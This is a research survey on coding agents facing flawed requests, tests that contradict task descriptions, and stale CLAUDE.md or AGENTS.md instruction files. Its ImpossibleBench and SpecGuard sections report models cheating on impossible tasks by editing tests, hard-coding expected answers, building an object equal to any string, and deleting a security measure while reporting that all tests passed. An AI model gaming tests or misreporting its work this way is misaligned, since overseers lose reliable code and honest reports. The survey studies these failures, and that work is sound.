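In the experiments described so far, the user's request was correct and something else misled the model. The request itself can also be faulty, which leaves the model without a reliable standard for judging the code, comments and documentation.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, studied three common defects. An ambiguous description has more than one reasonable meaning. An incomplete one leaves out something the programmer needs to know. A contradictory one makes demands that no program can satisfy together. One of their tasks, slightly shortened, shows all three:

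| Version | Request | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Get the n smallest items from a dataset | None |
| Ambiguous | Select the smallest of a data group | One item or several? |
| Incomplete | Get items from a dataset | Which items, and how many? |
| Contradictory | Get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only | Both demands hold only if n is 1 |

A reader can find the contradiction in the last row without opening the project. Other requests make sense by themselves but contradict the existing code or tests. In the earlier retry example, the user wants `fetch_report` to try up to three times in total. If an existing test requires `download.call_count == 4`, no version of the function can satisfy both the request and the test. A model will notice this only if it compares the request with the test.

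### Flawed descriptions of small functions

Larbi and colleagues took HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short Python problems, and had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in all three ways. Five reviewers checked the results, and the researchers corrected by hand any that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended defect. Seven models then wrote code from the flawed descriptions, and the researchers ran the original tests on it. The table shows Pass@1 for three of the larger models.

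| Model | Benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | HumanEval | 71.3% | 48.8% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | MBPP | 46.5% | 30.3% | 29.9% | 23.7% |

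Most of the failing programs ran without errors. On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote code that ran but gave wrong results for 24% of the original descriptions and 89% of the contradictory ones. A user who only checked that the program ran would not have noticed the problem.

The very low scores for contradictions are partly due to how answers are scored. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to write a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, so that `Hello` becomes `hELLO`. In the "contradictory" version, lowercase letters become uppercase and uppercase letters stay as they are. This clearly describes a different function, which returns `HELLO`. A model that follows it will fail because the tests still require `hELLO`, so for descriptions like this one, the score measures whether a model can guess the original description.

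In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) were stricter, requiring the original meaning to remain a plausible reading of each ambiguous task description in their benchmark, Orchid. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, whose Python problems rely more on libraries, and had DeepSeek-V3 write four ambiguous versions of each. One used a word with two meanings, one had unclear grammar, one used a phrase with two meanings and one left out a detail. People checked all four versions of 328 tasks.

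One request in Orchid is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list while keeping the order. For `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which leaves `[1, 3, 5]`.

Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, lost an average of 7.22 percentage points in Pass@1 when task descriptions were ambiguous. GPT-4 accounts for about half of the total loss, and the other five lost only about 4 points on average. GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks whatever the type of ambiguity, but only 4 to 13 points on HumanEval. Such a uniform drop on one benchmark suggests a cause other than the ambiguity, perhaps the format of GPT-4's answers.

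Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. Yang and colleagues collected five answers to each request and compared them in pairs. On HumanEval, the share of GPT-4's pairs with different test results rose from 14% to 28% with ambiguous requests. A user who asks once sees only one interpretation and may not realise that the model could have chosen another.

Some Orchid requests are wrong. The task in one original problem is to compute the product of a number's odd digits, but the rewritten task is to compute "the product of the digits". A careful reader wouldn't guess that the even digits don't count, so a model that passes the tests has probably recalled the original problem from its training data.

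### How often models question a request

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models point out a fault in a problem while answering it. They took 600 problems from HumanEval and an extended version of MBPP and made three faulty versions of each, 1,800 in total. In the first they deleted an important piece of information, in the second they deleted a randomly chosen kind of element (such as constants or operators), and in the third they inserted a false comment or hint like those in CodeCrash. They gave 15 models each faulty problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the question for errors first.

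| Model | Reported the fault unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% |

These five include the highest and lowest scores in both columns. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 did best but still missed more than four in ten faults, and o4-mini did worst. Both are reasoning models, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably make a model question the request. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could evidently recognise many faults that they didn't mention without the instruction.

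Li and colleagues counted fault reports only on faulty problems. A model that reported a fault in every problem would score 100%, so some of the improvement in the last column could come from models reporting faults more often in general, even in correct problems.

For Orchid, Yang and colleagues asked models whether a request was ambiguous, and mixed in the original, clear versions. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval requests containing a word with two meanings, but only about half of its warnings were right. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, it must have flagged around 94% of the clear ones too. Such warnings would be useless to a programmer, although a few of the supposedly clear requests may really have been ambiguous.

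Larbi and colleagues ran a similar test with 300 clear and 300 flawed descriptions. The best model scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and some scored below 0. The researchers conclude that models would write code from a flawed description anyway, but they didn't measure how often a model raised a problem while writing code.

### Tests that contradict the description

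In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests contradict the task description. They used 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent resolves a real issue (a bug report or feature request) in an open-source Python project. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests by either changing one expected value or adding a check that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the known correct solution could still pass.

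The prompt told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. A model could pass a flawed test only by breaking these instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On the tasks with one changed value, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer. One altered test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a type of object that equals any string. If that code stayed in the project, it could hide real errors later.

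Editing a wrong test is sometimes the right repair, though. One altered test required a Python class and its copy to be different objects, although copying a class in that way should return the same object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and explained why in a comment. This broke the rule against changing tests but made the test correct again. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to ImpossibleBench partly because inconsistent tests can lead to repairs that the agent openly discloses.

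*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a much worse case. The task required an agent to preserve a security measure that gives a user a new session identifier, but the altered test conflicted with that measure. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all the tests passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. The loosest prompt asked for code that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible on these tasks. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't tell them to pass the tests.

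On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving it a specific way to stop and ask for a human reduced the rate to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some models apparently cheat less when they are allowed to end the task without passing.

### Later models

More recent models still cheat on impossible tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham report a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench but don't describe how they measured it. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt warned against cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. The two sources used different tests, so their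 figures don't show whether one company's models cheat more than the other's.

CheatBench covers newer models but avoids obviously contradictory tasks. Phan and colleagues found no cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on its software tasks, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history. This result doesn't show how these models would handle a test that contradicts the request.

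Some models that appear to cheat may not have noticed the conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether the tests in each of the 349 SWE-bench tasks contradicted the description. They let it read the project and run code, and took the majority of five verdicts. It missed 39.8% of the conflicts. But if the 81% cheating rate comes from the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated on at least 41% of them despite being able to recognise the conflict when asked, so failing to notice can't explain those cases.

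The altered test doesn't always contradict the description. According to Biyani and Dvijotham, 51 of the 349 altered checks concern behaviour that the issue never mentions. For example, one issue is about joining empty matrices, but the alteration changes a number in a matrix multiplication check from 6 to 8. An agent could notice that the arithmetic is wrong, but not by comparing the test with the issue.

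SpecGuard is a tool for finding such conflicts before an agent starts work. One copy of a model reads the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small program in a formal language that states the intended behaviour. Another copy translates the tests into the same language, and a third connects the two. The proof checker Lean then confirms whether the intended behaviour would fail a test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the conflicts, but it reached no verdict on another 34.9%. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% when the model judged the tasks directly.

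### Mismatches that nobody planted

Conflicts like these also arise by accident in working projects. Biyani and Dvijotham searched GitHub for 2026 reports of incorrect tests and confirmed 22 real conflicts. SpecGuard found nine of them, wrongly found no conflict in one and reached no verdict on the other twelve. The search did not measure how common such conflicts are.

Benchmarks also contain accidental mismatches between task descriptions and tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports seven ambiguous problems among 154 hard ones from LiveCodeBench. A model can follow the descriptions of these problems and still fail, because in some the grader accepts only one of several answers that fit, and in others a test breaks the description's own rules.

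In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tried to remove such mismatches in advance from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of changes to real repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each description from the developers' tests. Two models then attempted the tasks without seeing those tests, and between them solved 78%. For each unsolved task, the researchers looked for anything the tests required but the description left out, and either rewrote the description or kept the task as hard but fair. Models from three families then had to accept each description as consistent with its tests. Without checks like these, a benchmark can count a fault in the description as a failure by the agent.

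In ImpossibleBench and SpecGuard, the description is always right and the test is wrong, but a real bug report can be wrong. A user might report a deliberate limit as a bug, or correctly describe a crash but blame the wrong function. An agent that had learned to always trust the description over the tests would then damage working code. Neither experiment measures how often this happens.

### Complying, asking or stopping

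The best response depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a request has an obvious reading and the change is easy to undo, the model can follow that reading and say what it assumed. If two readings lead to different results and nothing in the project shows which is intended, it is better for the model to ask. Rules in an instruction file can settle some of these choices in advance. When the request contradicts a test, the model can often do part of the work. In the retry example, it could implement three attempts, let the test that expects four attempts fail, and tell the user about the conflict.

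A score based on passing tests gives a model no credit for asking a question or stopping. In the studies by Larbi et al. and Yang et al., a model that replied with a sensible question would score zero, the same as one that wrote nonsense. Training that rewards only passing tests would have the same problem and could teach a model to guess.

ImpossibleBench avoids this by counting a pass as a failure, but a low score doesn't always mean the model behaved well. A model that stops and reports the conflict scores zero, and so does one that tries to cheat and fails. Someone has to read the model's output to tell them apart. A useful measure would also include requests with no errors or contradictions, since a model that stops too often is a nuisance.

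### From new functions to edits

In HumanEval and MBPP, models write new functions with no project around them, whereas a model editing code can use the project to interpret a vague request. If every similar function in a file keeps one copy of each duplicate, "remove duplicate occurrences" probably means to keep one copy as well. Ambiguous and incomplete descriptions may therefore cause smaller losses in editing. The losses won't disappear, since models in AdaptEval did much worse with a one-sentence summary than with detailed instructions, even though they could see the rest of the file.

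Contradictions may be a bigger problem in editing, because a request can conflict with any of the existing code, tests and documentation. When Zhong and colleagues changed one value in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. They also gave the models more tools on SWE-bench, so project size isn't the only difference. Still, good behaviour on a single function is weak evidence that a model will behave as well in a real repository.

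## Outdated instruction files in coding agents

The harness loads the instruction file in every session, so a wrong line in it can mislead an agent even if the agent's user has never opened the file.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) compares these files to a README, the document that introduces a software project, except that they are written for agents. Besides commands and conventions, they usually describe how the project is organised. Maintainers mostly make small additions and delete little, so outdated lines are likely to stay.

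### How the file reaches the model

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how Claude Code loads its instruction files. When someone starts the agent in a folder, the harness looks for a CLAUDE.md file there and in every folder above it. It joins all the files it finds, starting with the outermost. It adds a file from a subfolder only when the model reads something in that subfolder.

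According to an Anthropic help page, the model receives the instruction file's text as a user message immediately after the system prompt (the harness's own standing instructions). The harness doesn't reread the file on each turn, so a correction made during a session normally takes effect in the next session. It takes effect sooner if the user compacts the conversation or opens the file through a menu.

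Codex works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says Codex starts with the user's own file, then goes from the top of the project down to the current folder, taking at most one file from each folder. It stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. If the instructions look stale, OpenAI recommends restarting Codex. This loads the latest text from disk but doesn't check whether that text still matches the code.

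Neither harness forces the model to obey the file. Anthropic calls the file context rather than enforced configuration, and advises users to review it periodically and remove outdated or conflicting lines. It also recommends concrete instructions, such as "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" instead of "Keep files organized". The concrete line is far more useful, but it makes review more necessary because it becomes false as soon as someone moves the handlers.

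### A true line that became false

On 30 March 2026, the hosted database company Supabase (2026) condensed about 21 files of agent rules for the editor Cursor into a short CLAUDE.md and several skills, which are instructions that Claude Code opens when they are relevant to a task. The new CLAUDE.md recorded that Studio, the company's dashboard, used version 18 of React, a library for building web interfaces. One skill included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns because Studio used React 18.

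Both lines were true that day but became false when Studio moved to React 19. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu give this as a real example of a stale instruction, which stayed out of date for 13 days. Another, in OpenAI's Codex repository, stayed out of date for 24 days.

An agent that followed the React line after the upgrade would probably have written working code in an older style. For example, React 18 needs a wrapper called `forwardRef` to pass certain references into a component. React 19 no longer needs it but still accepts it, so the older code could still pass every test.

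The React instruction is a stale convention, meaning an outdated rule for how to write new code. Other lines describe the repository, such as the command that runs the tests, the location of some code, or the procedure for adding a component. If a folder moves, a command that names it fails, and the agent can see that the line is wrong. Code that follows an outdated convention usually still runs, so the agent gets no such error. Even if the agent notices that an instruction conflicts with the existing code, the conflict alone doesn't show which is right, as with a comment that contradicts the code. The team may have adopted a new rule and not yet converted the old code.

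In the earlier retry example, an instruction file might say that all delays are in seconds, which was true before the program switched to milliseconds. If an agent follows the file when adding a new delay function, it gets no error message, and the program ends up with some delays in seconds and others in milliseconds.

### Conventions that the code has abandoned

Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects with conflicts of this kind, covering 16 kinds of convention. One conflict was between `print` and Python's `logging` module, which sends messages to a log that the program can filter or store. A minimal version, invented here, could have this line in its instruction file:

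```text
Report progress with print().
```

The existing code would do something else:

```python
log = logging.getLogger("orders")

def import_orders(path):
    log.info("Reading %s", path)
    return read_rows(path)
```

An agent asked to add a function that exports orders has to choose one of the two. In the experiment, Claude Code and Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, each added a feature to every project, with and without an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence. Each combination was run twice, for a total of 320 runs.

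Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and only 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still mostly followed the file. The models in CtxBugGen, by contrast, seldom showed any sign of detecting the fault they copied.

Xu and Wu counted these warnings by having Claude Opus judge each final reply separately. They fixed the criterion before the first run, and the judge was not told which agent had written a reply or whether the extra sentence was present. It had to quote the sentence that stated the conflict, which makes a false count less likely. Such a warning is useful to a reader, but by then the code already follows the wrong convention, and in an automated run there may be no one to read it.

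Codex CLI sometimes did more damage. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, although the task was to add a feature. The project's tests failed in 17 of those runs. In the example above, a rewrite would replace `log.info` with `print`, and any test that looks for the message in the log would fail.

These rewrites seem to explain every failed test run. Across both agents, 143 of the 160 runs without the sentence (89.4%) passed the tests, leaving exactly 17 failures. New code that only followed the stale convention apparently broke nothing, so the tests did not detect it. A project could therefore accumulate two styles of the same thing for months without failing a test.

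With the extra sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code. The rewrites stopped and every run passed its tests. Both harnesses load the user's file before the project's, so the stale line came after the extra sentence, but the sentence still worked. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to training that ranks instructions above tool output.

The effect of the sentence is too large to be noise, but the file was by design the outdated source in every project. The results therefore can't show how often the sentence would do harm when the file is right and the old code is due for replacement.

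### A correct standard, an outdated one and none

Agents might follow an instruction file because it requires sensible code they would have written anyway. Mohammadi and colleagues, whose invented libraries were described earlier, tested this with a written standard that required the worse option.

Their project had a file named STYLE.md with ten rules, and existing modules that showed how the code handled the same ten matters. The agent wrote a series of handlers, functions that each process one kind of request. Here is an invented example in the better style:

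```python
def handle_refund(payload):
    cents = payload.get("cents", 0)
    created = datetime.now(timezone.utc)
    return {"cents": cents, "created": created}
```

The worse style looks like this:

```python
def handleRefund(payload):
    dollars = payload["cents"] / 100
    created = datetime.now()
    return {"dollars": dollars, "created": created}
```

The second version stores money as a floating-point number, which can introduce rounding errors, and records a time without its time zone. It also stops with an error if the amount is missing. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, stopping may be better than silently refunding nothing. But the researchers applied the same definition of "better" throughout, so their choice of definition doesn't bias the comparison between conditions.

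A script gave the agent one task at a time and released the next only when the handler for the previous task existed. Each task needed different arithmetic. The researchers added these restrictions because agents in earlier designs had read the whole list and produced all the answers with one command.

In the first experiment, the code contradicted either four or all ten of the rules. Across 39 trials, with three models in one harness and another agent in a second, the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision, whether the standard prescribed good practice and the code showed bad practice or the reverse. No agent edited either source to remove the contradiction. The models' default preferences can't explain the reversed result, since a model would be unlikely to choose all the worse options without being told to.

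The second experiment compared a correct standard, no standard and an outdated standard that required the worse forms. The table shows how often the agents wrote the better form.

| What the agent had | Trials | Scored decisions | Better form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 10 | 1,125 | 100% |
| Only the code, showing the convention | 10 | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse form | 10 | 1,195 | 0% |

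The first experiment in the paper had 39 trials, and the comparison in the table had another 30. Each of the comparison's three conditions had ten trials of 12 tasks, with ten choices per task, and so could have produced 1,200 decisions. The researchers counted a choice only if the handler contained exactly one of the two forms, which removed 215 of the possible 3,600 decisions and left 3,385. The main text gives this total, and the appendix gives its three parts.

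The percentages are less precise than the thousands of decisions suggest, because decisions within one trial are not independent. An agent that has written one handler in a certain style will probably write the next one the same way. The 33% figure is therefore less certain, but the difference between 0% and 100% is still beyond doubt, because all trials within the first row gave the same result, as did all trials within the last row.

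Even with no instruction against it, the agents wrote the better form in only a third of their decisions, although the repository's code already showed it. Repository precedent was evidently a weak guide, and an outdated convention file removed even that limited influence. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than leaving it in place. Having a correct file is far better than either option.

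Instructions in the tasks to read STYLE.md may have made the agent more likely to follow it. In an early version of the condition without a standard, every task still included an instruction to reread the missing file, so the researchers rebuilt that condition. This suggests that the tasks in the other conditions also included the instruction. A direct order to read a file gives it more weight than a line loaded at the start of a session and never mentioned again.

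### Commands, locations and procedures

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied lines that real projects had left behind. They searched GitHub for active projects with an instruction file and used a script to find paths that had once existed but no longer did. They then kept only lines that told the agent to do something, named code that had moved (so that a corrected version was possible), and came from projects whose tests could run. Three lines met all the requirements:

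- **A test command.** The file in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` on 14 July 2026.
- **A code location.** The file in cog, which packages machine learning models, says that `python/cog/base_predictor.py` contains a certain interface. The project removed that file in February 2026 and moved the interface to another.
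- **A procedure.** The file in aghub, a program written in Rust, lists the steps for adding an agent. The first step puts new code in `crates/core/src/agents/`, a folder that the project removed in March 2026. A second instruction file in the same project already gave the new location.

People edited the pyflow file twice after its line became false, the aghub file four times and the cog file 13 times. Each time, they added or changed other things but did not update the outdated line.

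The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects and asked agents to fix them, 22 tasks in all. Half the bug reports named the faulty function, and the others were vague, such as "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong". Each task came in three versions that differed only in the instruction file, where the line was stale, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every version five to seven times in Claude Code, for a total of 732 runs.

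The table shows how many runs used the outdated path, by running, reading or writing something there.

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The effect of a stale line depended more on the task than on the line itself. An agent that fixes a bug normally runs the tests, so nearly every agent in the first project needed the test command. In cog, none of the bugs required the file named in the instructions. The researchers chose those tasks to test whether a stale line would distract an agent working nearby, and it never did. The result doesn't show that agents generally distrust file locations given in instructions.

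The procedure falls in between because how much the agents needed it depended on the wording of the bug report. With a vague report, Haiku searched the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. With a report that named the function, Haiku usually searched for the function by name, and it searched the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. A stale line can also lead an agent away from correct information in the request. Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs, even though the report named the module that now contains the function.

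The agent mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of the 133 runs that used an old path. A person reading the log of one of the other runs would see the agent run a command that doesn't work, with no clue that the command came from the project's instruction file.

### A test run with no tests

The outdated test command failed in a way that looked like success. An agent would run something like this:

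```text
$ pytest tests/ifds | tail -20
no tests ran in 0.00s
ERROR: file or directory not found: tests/ifds
$ echo $?
0
```

The test program pytest can't find the folder, so it runs no tests and ends with an error. But the agent has sent its output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, to keep long test reports out of the context. When two commands are joined like this, the shell normally reports only whether the last one worked. `tail` succeeded, so the shell reports 0, the code for success, which the final command in the example displays.

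Every run that used the outdated command shortened its output with `tail` or `head`. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

The printed output still showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet generally read it and tried again. In 16 of its 38 runs, Haiku used shell commands that discarded error messages, which made it harder to notice that no tests had run.

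Mehtiyev and colleagues show the effect in one task where the planted bug was a reversed condition. With all three versions of the instruction file, Sonnet found and fixed the bug with one search, one read and one edit. Checking the fix then took one tool call when the file gave the corrected command, two when it gave no command and three when it gave the stale one.

Across the eight pyflow tasks, Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale command, about a third more than the 5.8 it needed with the corrected one. It made more calls with the stale command in seven of the eight tasks. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied so much that correcting the command could have either reduced or increased its tool calls.

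The procedure led each model to make about two extra calls when the report was vague and almost none when the report named the function. Even when Sonnet searched the old folder, it usually had another way to find the code.

### Why success rates hid the cost

In pyflow, the agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs in each condition, whether they had the stale command, the corrected one or none. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would therefore have shown no effect. Reading the patches would not have revealed much either, because in four of the eight tasks all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch, whatever the instruction file contained.

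Two tool calls add little work to fixing one bug, but the extra work recurs in every session that uses the stale line. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare the line to a debt, with this recurring work as the interest and a one-line edit as the repayment. The total extra work for a project depends on how often its agents need the line, which the study did not measure. An outdated test command is probably among the lines that add the most work, since most tasks end with a test.

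The bugs were also small and easy to fix, and the first attempt was usually right. On a harder task, an agent could accept a wrong fix if it trusted a check that reported success without running any tests. The experiment did not find this, but it was unlikely to occur on such easy tasks.

### Correcting the line or deleting it

Deleting the outdated instruction prevented most visits to the old folder, but only correcting it prevented all of them. After the researchers deleted it from aghub's file, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, all with vague bug reports. Nothing in the project named that folder any more, but the agents guessed it from how the rest of the code was arranged.

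With the test command deleted, the agents almost never tried the old test folder. But Sonnet still needed 7.8 tool calls, as many as with the stale command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

This result and Mohammadi and colleagues' both favour correcting outdated instructions. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated convention file over leaving it in place, but in their test the correct standard did much better than no standard. The two studies differ on how much deletion helps, which makes sense because an outdated convention can push an agent towards worse code, whereas the test command only slowed it down.

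### Who finds out

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agents later ran tests that existed or found the code in its new folder, typically within two calls of the first mistake. Most searched the repository for it. They then finished the task but left the instruction file unchanged.

None of the 732 runs edited an instruction file, and no final report recommended correcting the outdated line. Only 21 of the 133 reports mentioned the mismatch. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of 20 when the bug report was vague. With the specific bug report, it usually encountered the bad command while checking its fix, so the problem came up shortly before it wrote its summary. With the vague one, it encountered the command at the start, while trying to reproduce the bug.

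Agents that noticed an outdated file did not fix it either. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md in its final report, often adding that it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug. This is reasonable for an agent that has to stay within the request, as the prompts of several agents require. The bug reports did not ask for documentation changes, and the study doesn't show what the agents would have done if asked. But the next session starts with the same outdated line, and usually no one has told the maintainer about it.

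### Why the agents obeyed some lines and ignored others

In the first two studies, agents obeyed almost completely, while Mehtiyev and colleagues found rates ranging from 98% to zero. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Xu and Wu asked agents to write new features, and Mohammadi and colleagues asked for new handlers. In both cases the agent had to choose one form or the other, so the rule was always relevant. Fixing a bug in cog, by contrast, never required the agent to decide where the interface was. When the task did require the stale line, as with the test command, agents followed it about as often as they had followed the conventions.

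The agents also had other places to start. An agent that has the name of a faulty function can search for it without consulting the procedure for adding a component. An agent writing a new handler can't bypass a style rule this way, because it has to choose how to name functions and represent money.

Stale conventions and stale paths also differ in what happens after an agent follows them. Code written to a stale convention usually runs, so nothing prompts the agent to change it, and the convention remains in the finished code. An agent that follows a stale path finds that the folder doesn't exist and looks elsewhere, so the finished code shows no sign that the agent followed the instruction. If Mehtiyev and colleagues had examined only the finished code, as the other two studies mostly did, they would have concluded that stale instructions had no effect.

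The harness probably doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Code followed stale conventions in Xu and Wu's study but didn't follow the stale location in cog. The models may explain some of it. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested two models from one company on three projects, each with only one kind of stale line, so their results can't separate the effect of a command, a location or a procedure from the effect of the project and its tasks.

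## Which source agents follow when text and code disagree, and why

The agents in the previous section usually followed a written convention when the code contradicted it. But few projects have a written rule for every choice, and without one an agent can rely only on the existing code and its own habits. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three influences in 5,625 runs.

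They used a small Python program that manages tasks and projects over the web. Six files each handle one kind of request: creating, updating and listing tasks, and the same for projects. The agent had to add a seventh handler, which returns a single task. Six details of the work could go either way, and the hidden tests accepted both options:

| Choice | Usual option | Opposite option |
|---|---|---|
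| Task number in the response | `"id": 1` | `"id": "1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Shape of the response | Plain fields | Fields wrapped in `"data"` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Missing task | Return a 404 error directly | Raise an error that central code handles |
| Label for a priority | Look it up in a dictionary | Chain of `if` and `elif` |

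Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. They ran each agent 15 times in each condition.

### Existing code against habit

When the researchers removed all six existing handlers, the agents chose the option in the middle column in 359 of 360 runs. Most of these options are the most direct way to write the code in Python. The researchers then restored the handlers, with every one rewritten to use the opposite option, and the agents used that option in 359 of 360 runs. For example, agents used a dictionary for priority labels in 59 of 60 runs without handlers, and in none of 60 runs when every handler used `if` and `elif`.

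This is strong evidence that repository precedent, a pattern already present in a project's code, can override a habit. However, the task description in this part of the study told agents to follow the existing code's conventions. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues described earlier, agents with no written standard used the form shown in the code only 33% of the time. The instruction may explain much of the difference between the two results, although the projects and models also differed.

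### Which files the agents copied

Existing code often contains more than one pattern, so Zhu and colleagues changed only some of the handlers. The table shows how often agents adopted the changed pattern, averaged over the four agents and six choices.

| Handlers changed | Only task handlers changed | Only project handlers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

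In the last row, three files use one pattern and three use the other, and the agents almost always followed the task files. They had not simply missed the project files. Those files were in Sonnet's context in all 45 of its runs where project handlers returned the number as text, and it discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of those runs.

The task files are more closely related to the new handler but are also in a different place in the project, so the study can't separate the effects of relatedness and location. Distance within the model's context seems a less likely explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues put a required fact up to 128,000 characters away from the instruction that needed it, and agents used the fact as reliably as when it was adjacent. No other source contradicted that fact, so distance might still matter when sources conflict.

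The choice of task file also mattered. Within each half of the table, the number of changed files is the same and only the choice of files differs. Each figure is the number of runs, out of 15, that adopted the changed pattern.

| Agent and choice | Create | Update | List | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, task number | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |
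| GPT-6 Sol, task number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, task number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, field names | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

For GPT-6 Sol, moving one of two examples from the create file to the list file changed adoption from 0% to 100%. For field names, Sonnet followed one example in the list file more often than two examples in the other files. Opus showed no detectable effect of placement. The researchers don't explain why the list file had so much influence. Perhaps it was the best template for the new handler, since both return existing tasks, while the other two files change them.

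A team that has converted most of its code to a new pattern can't assume that agents will use the new pattern. An agent can still copy the old one from a single unconverted file if that file closely resembles the code it has to write.

### Four open-source projects

The researchers repeated the comparison for two of the six choices in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, 945 solutions passed the tests and could be classified, and all of them followed the code for the same kind of data, such as tasks. Changing the handlers for a different kind of data made no difference.

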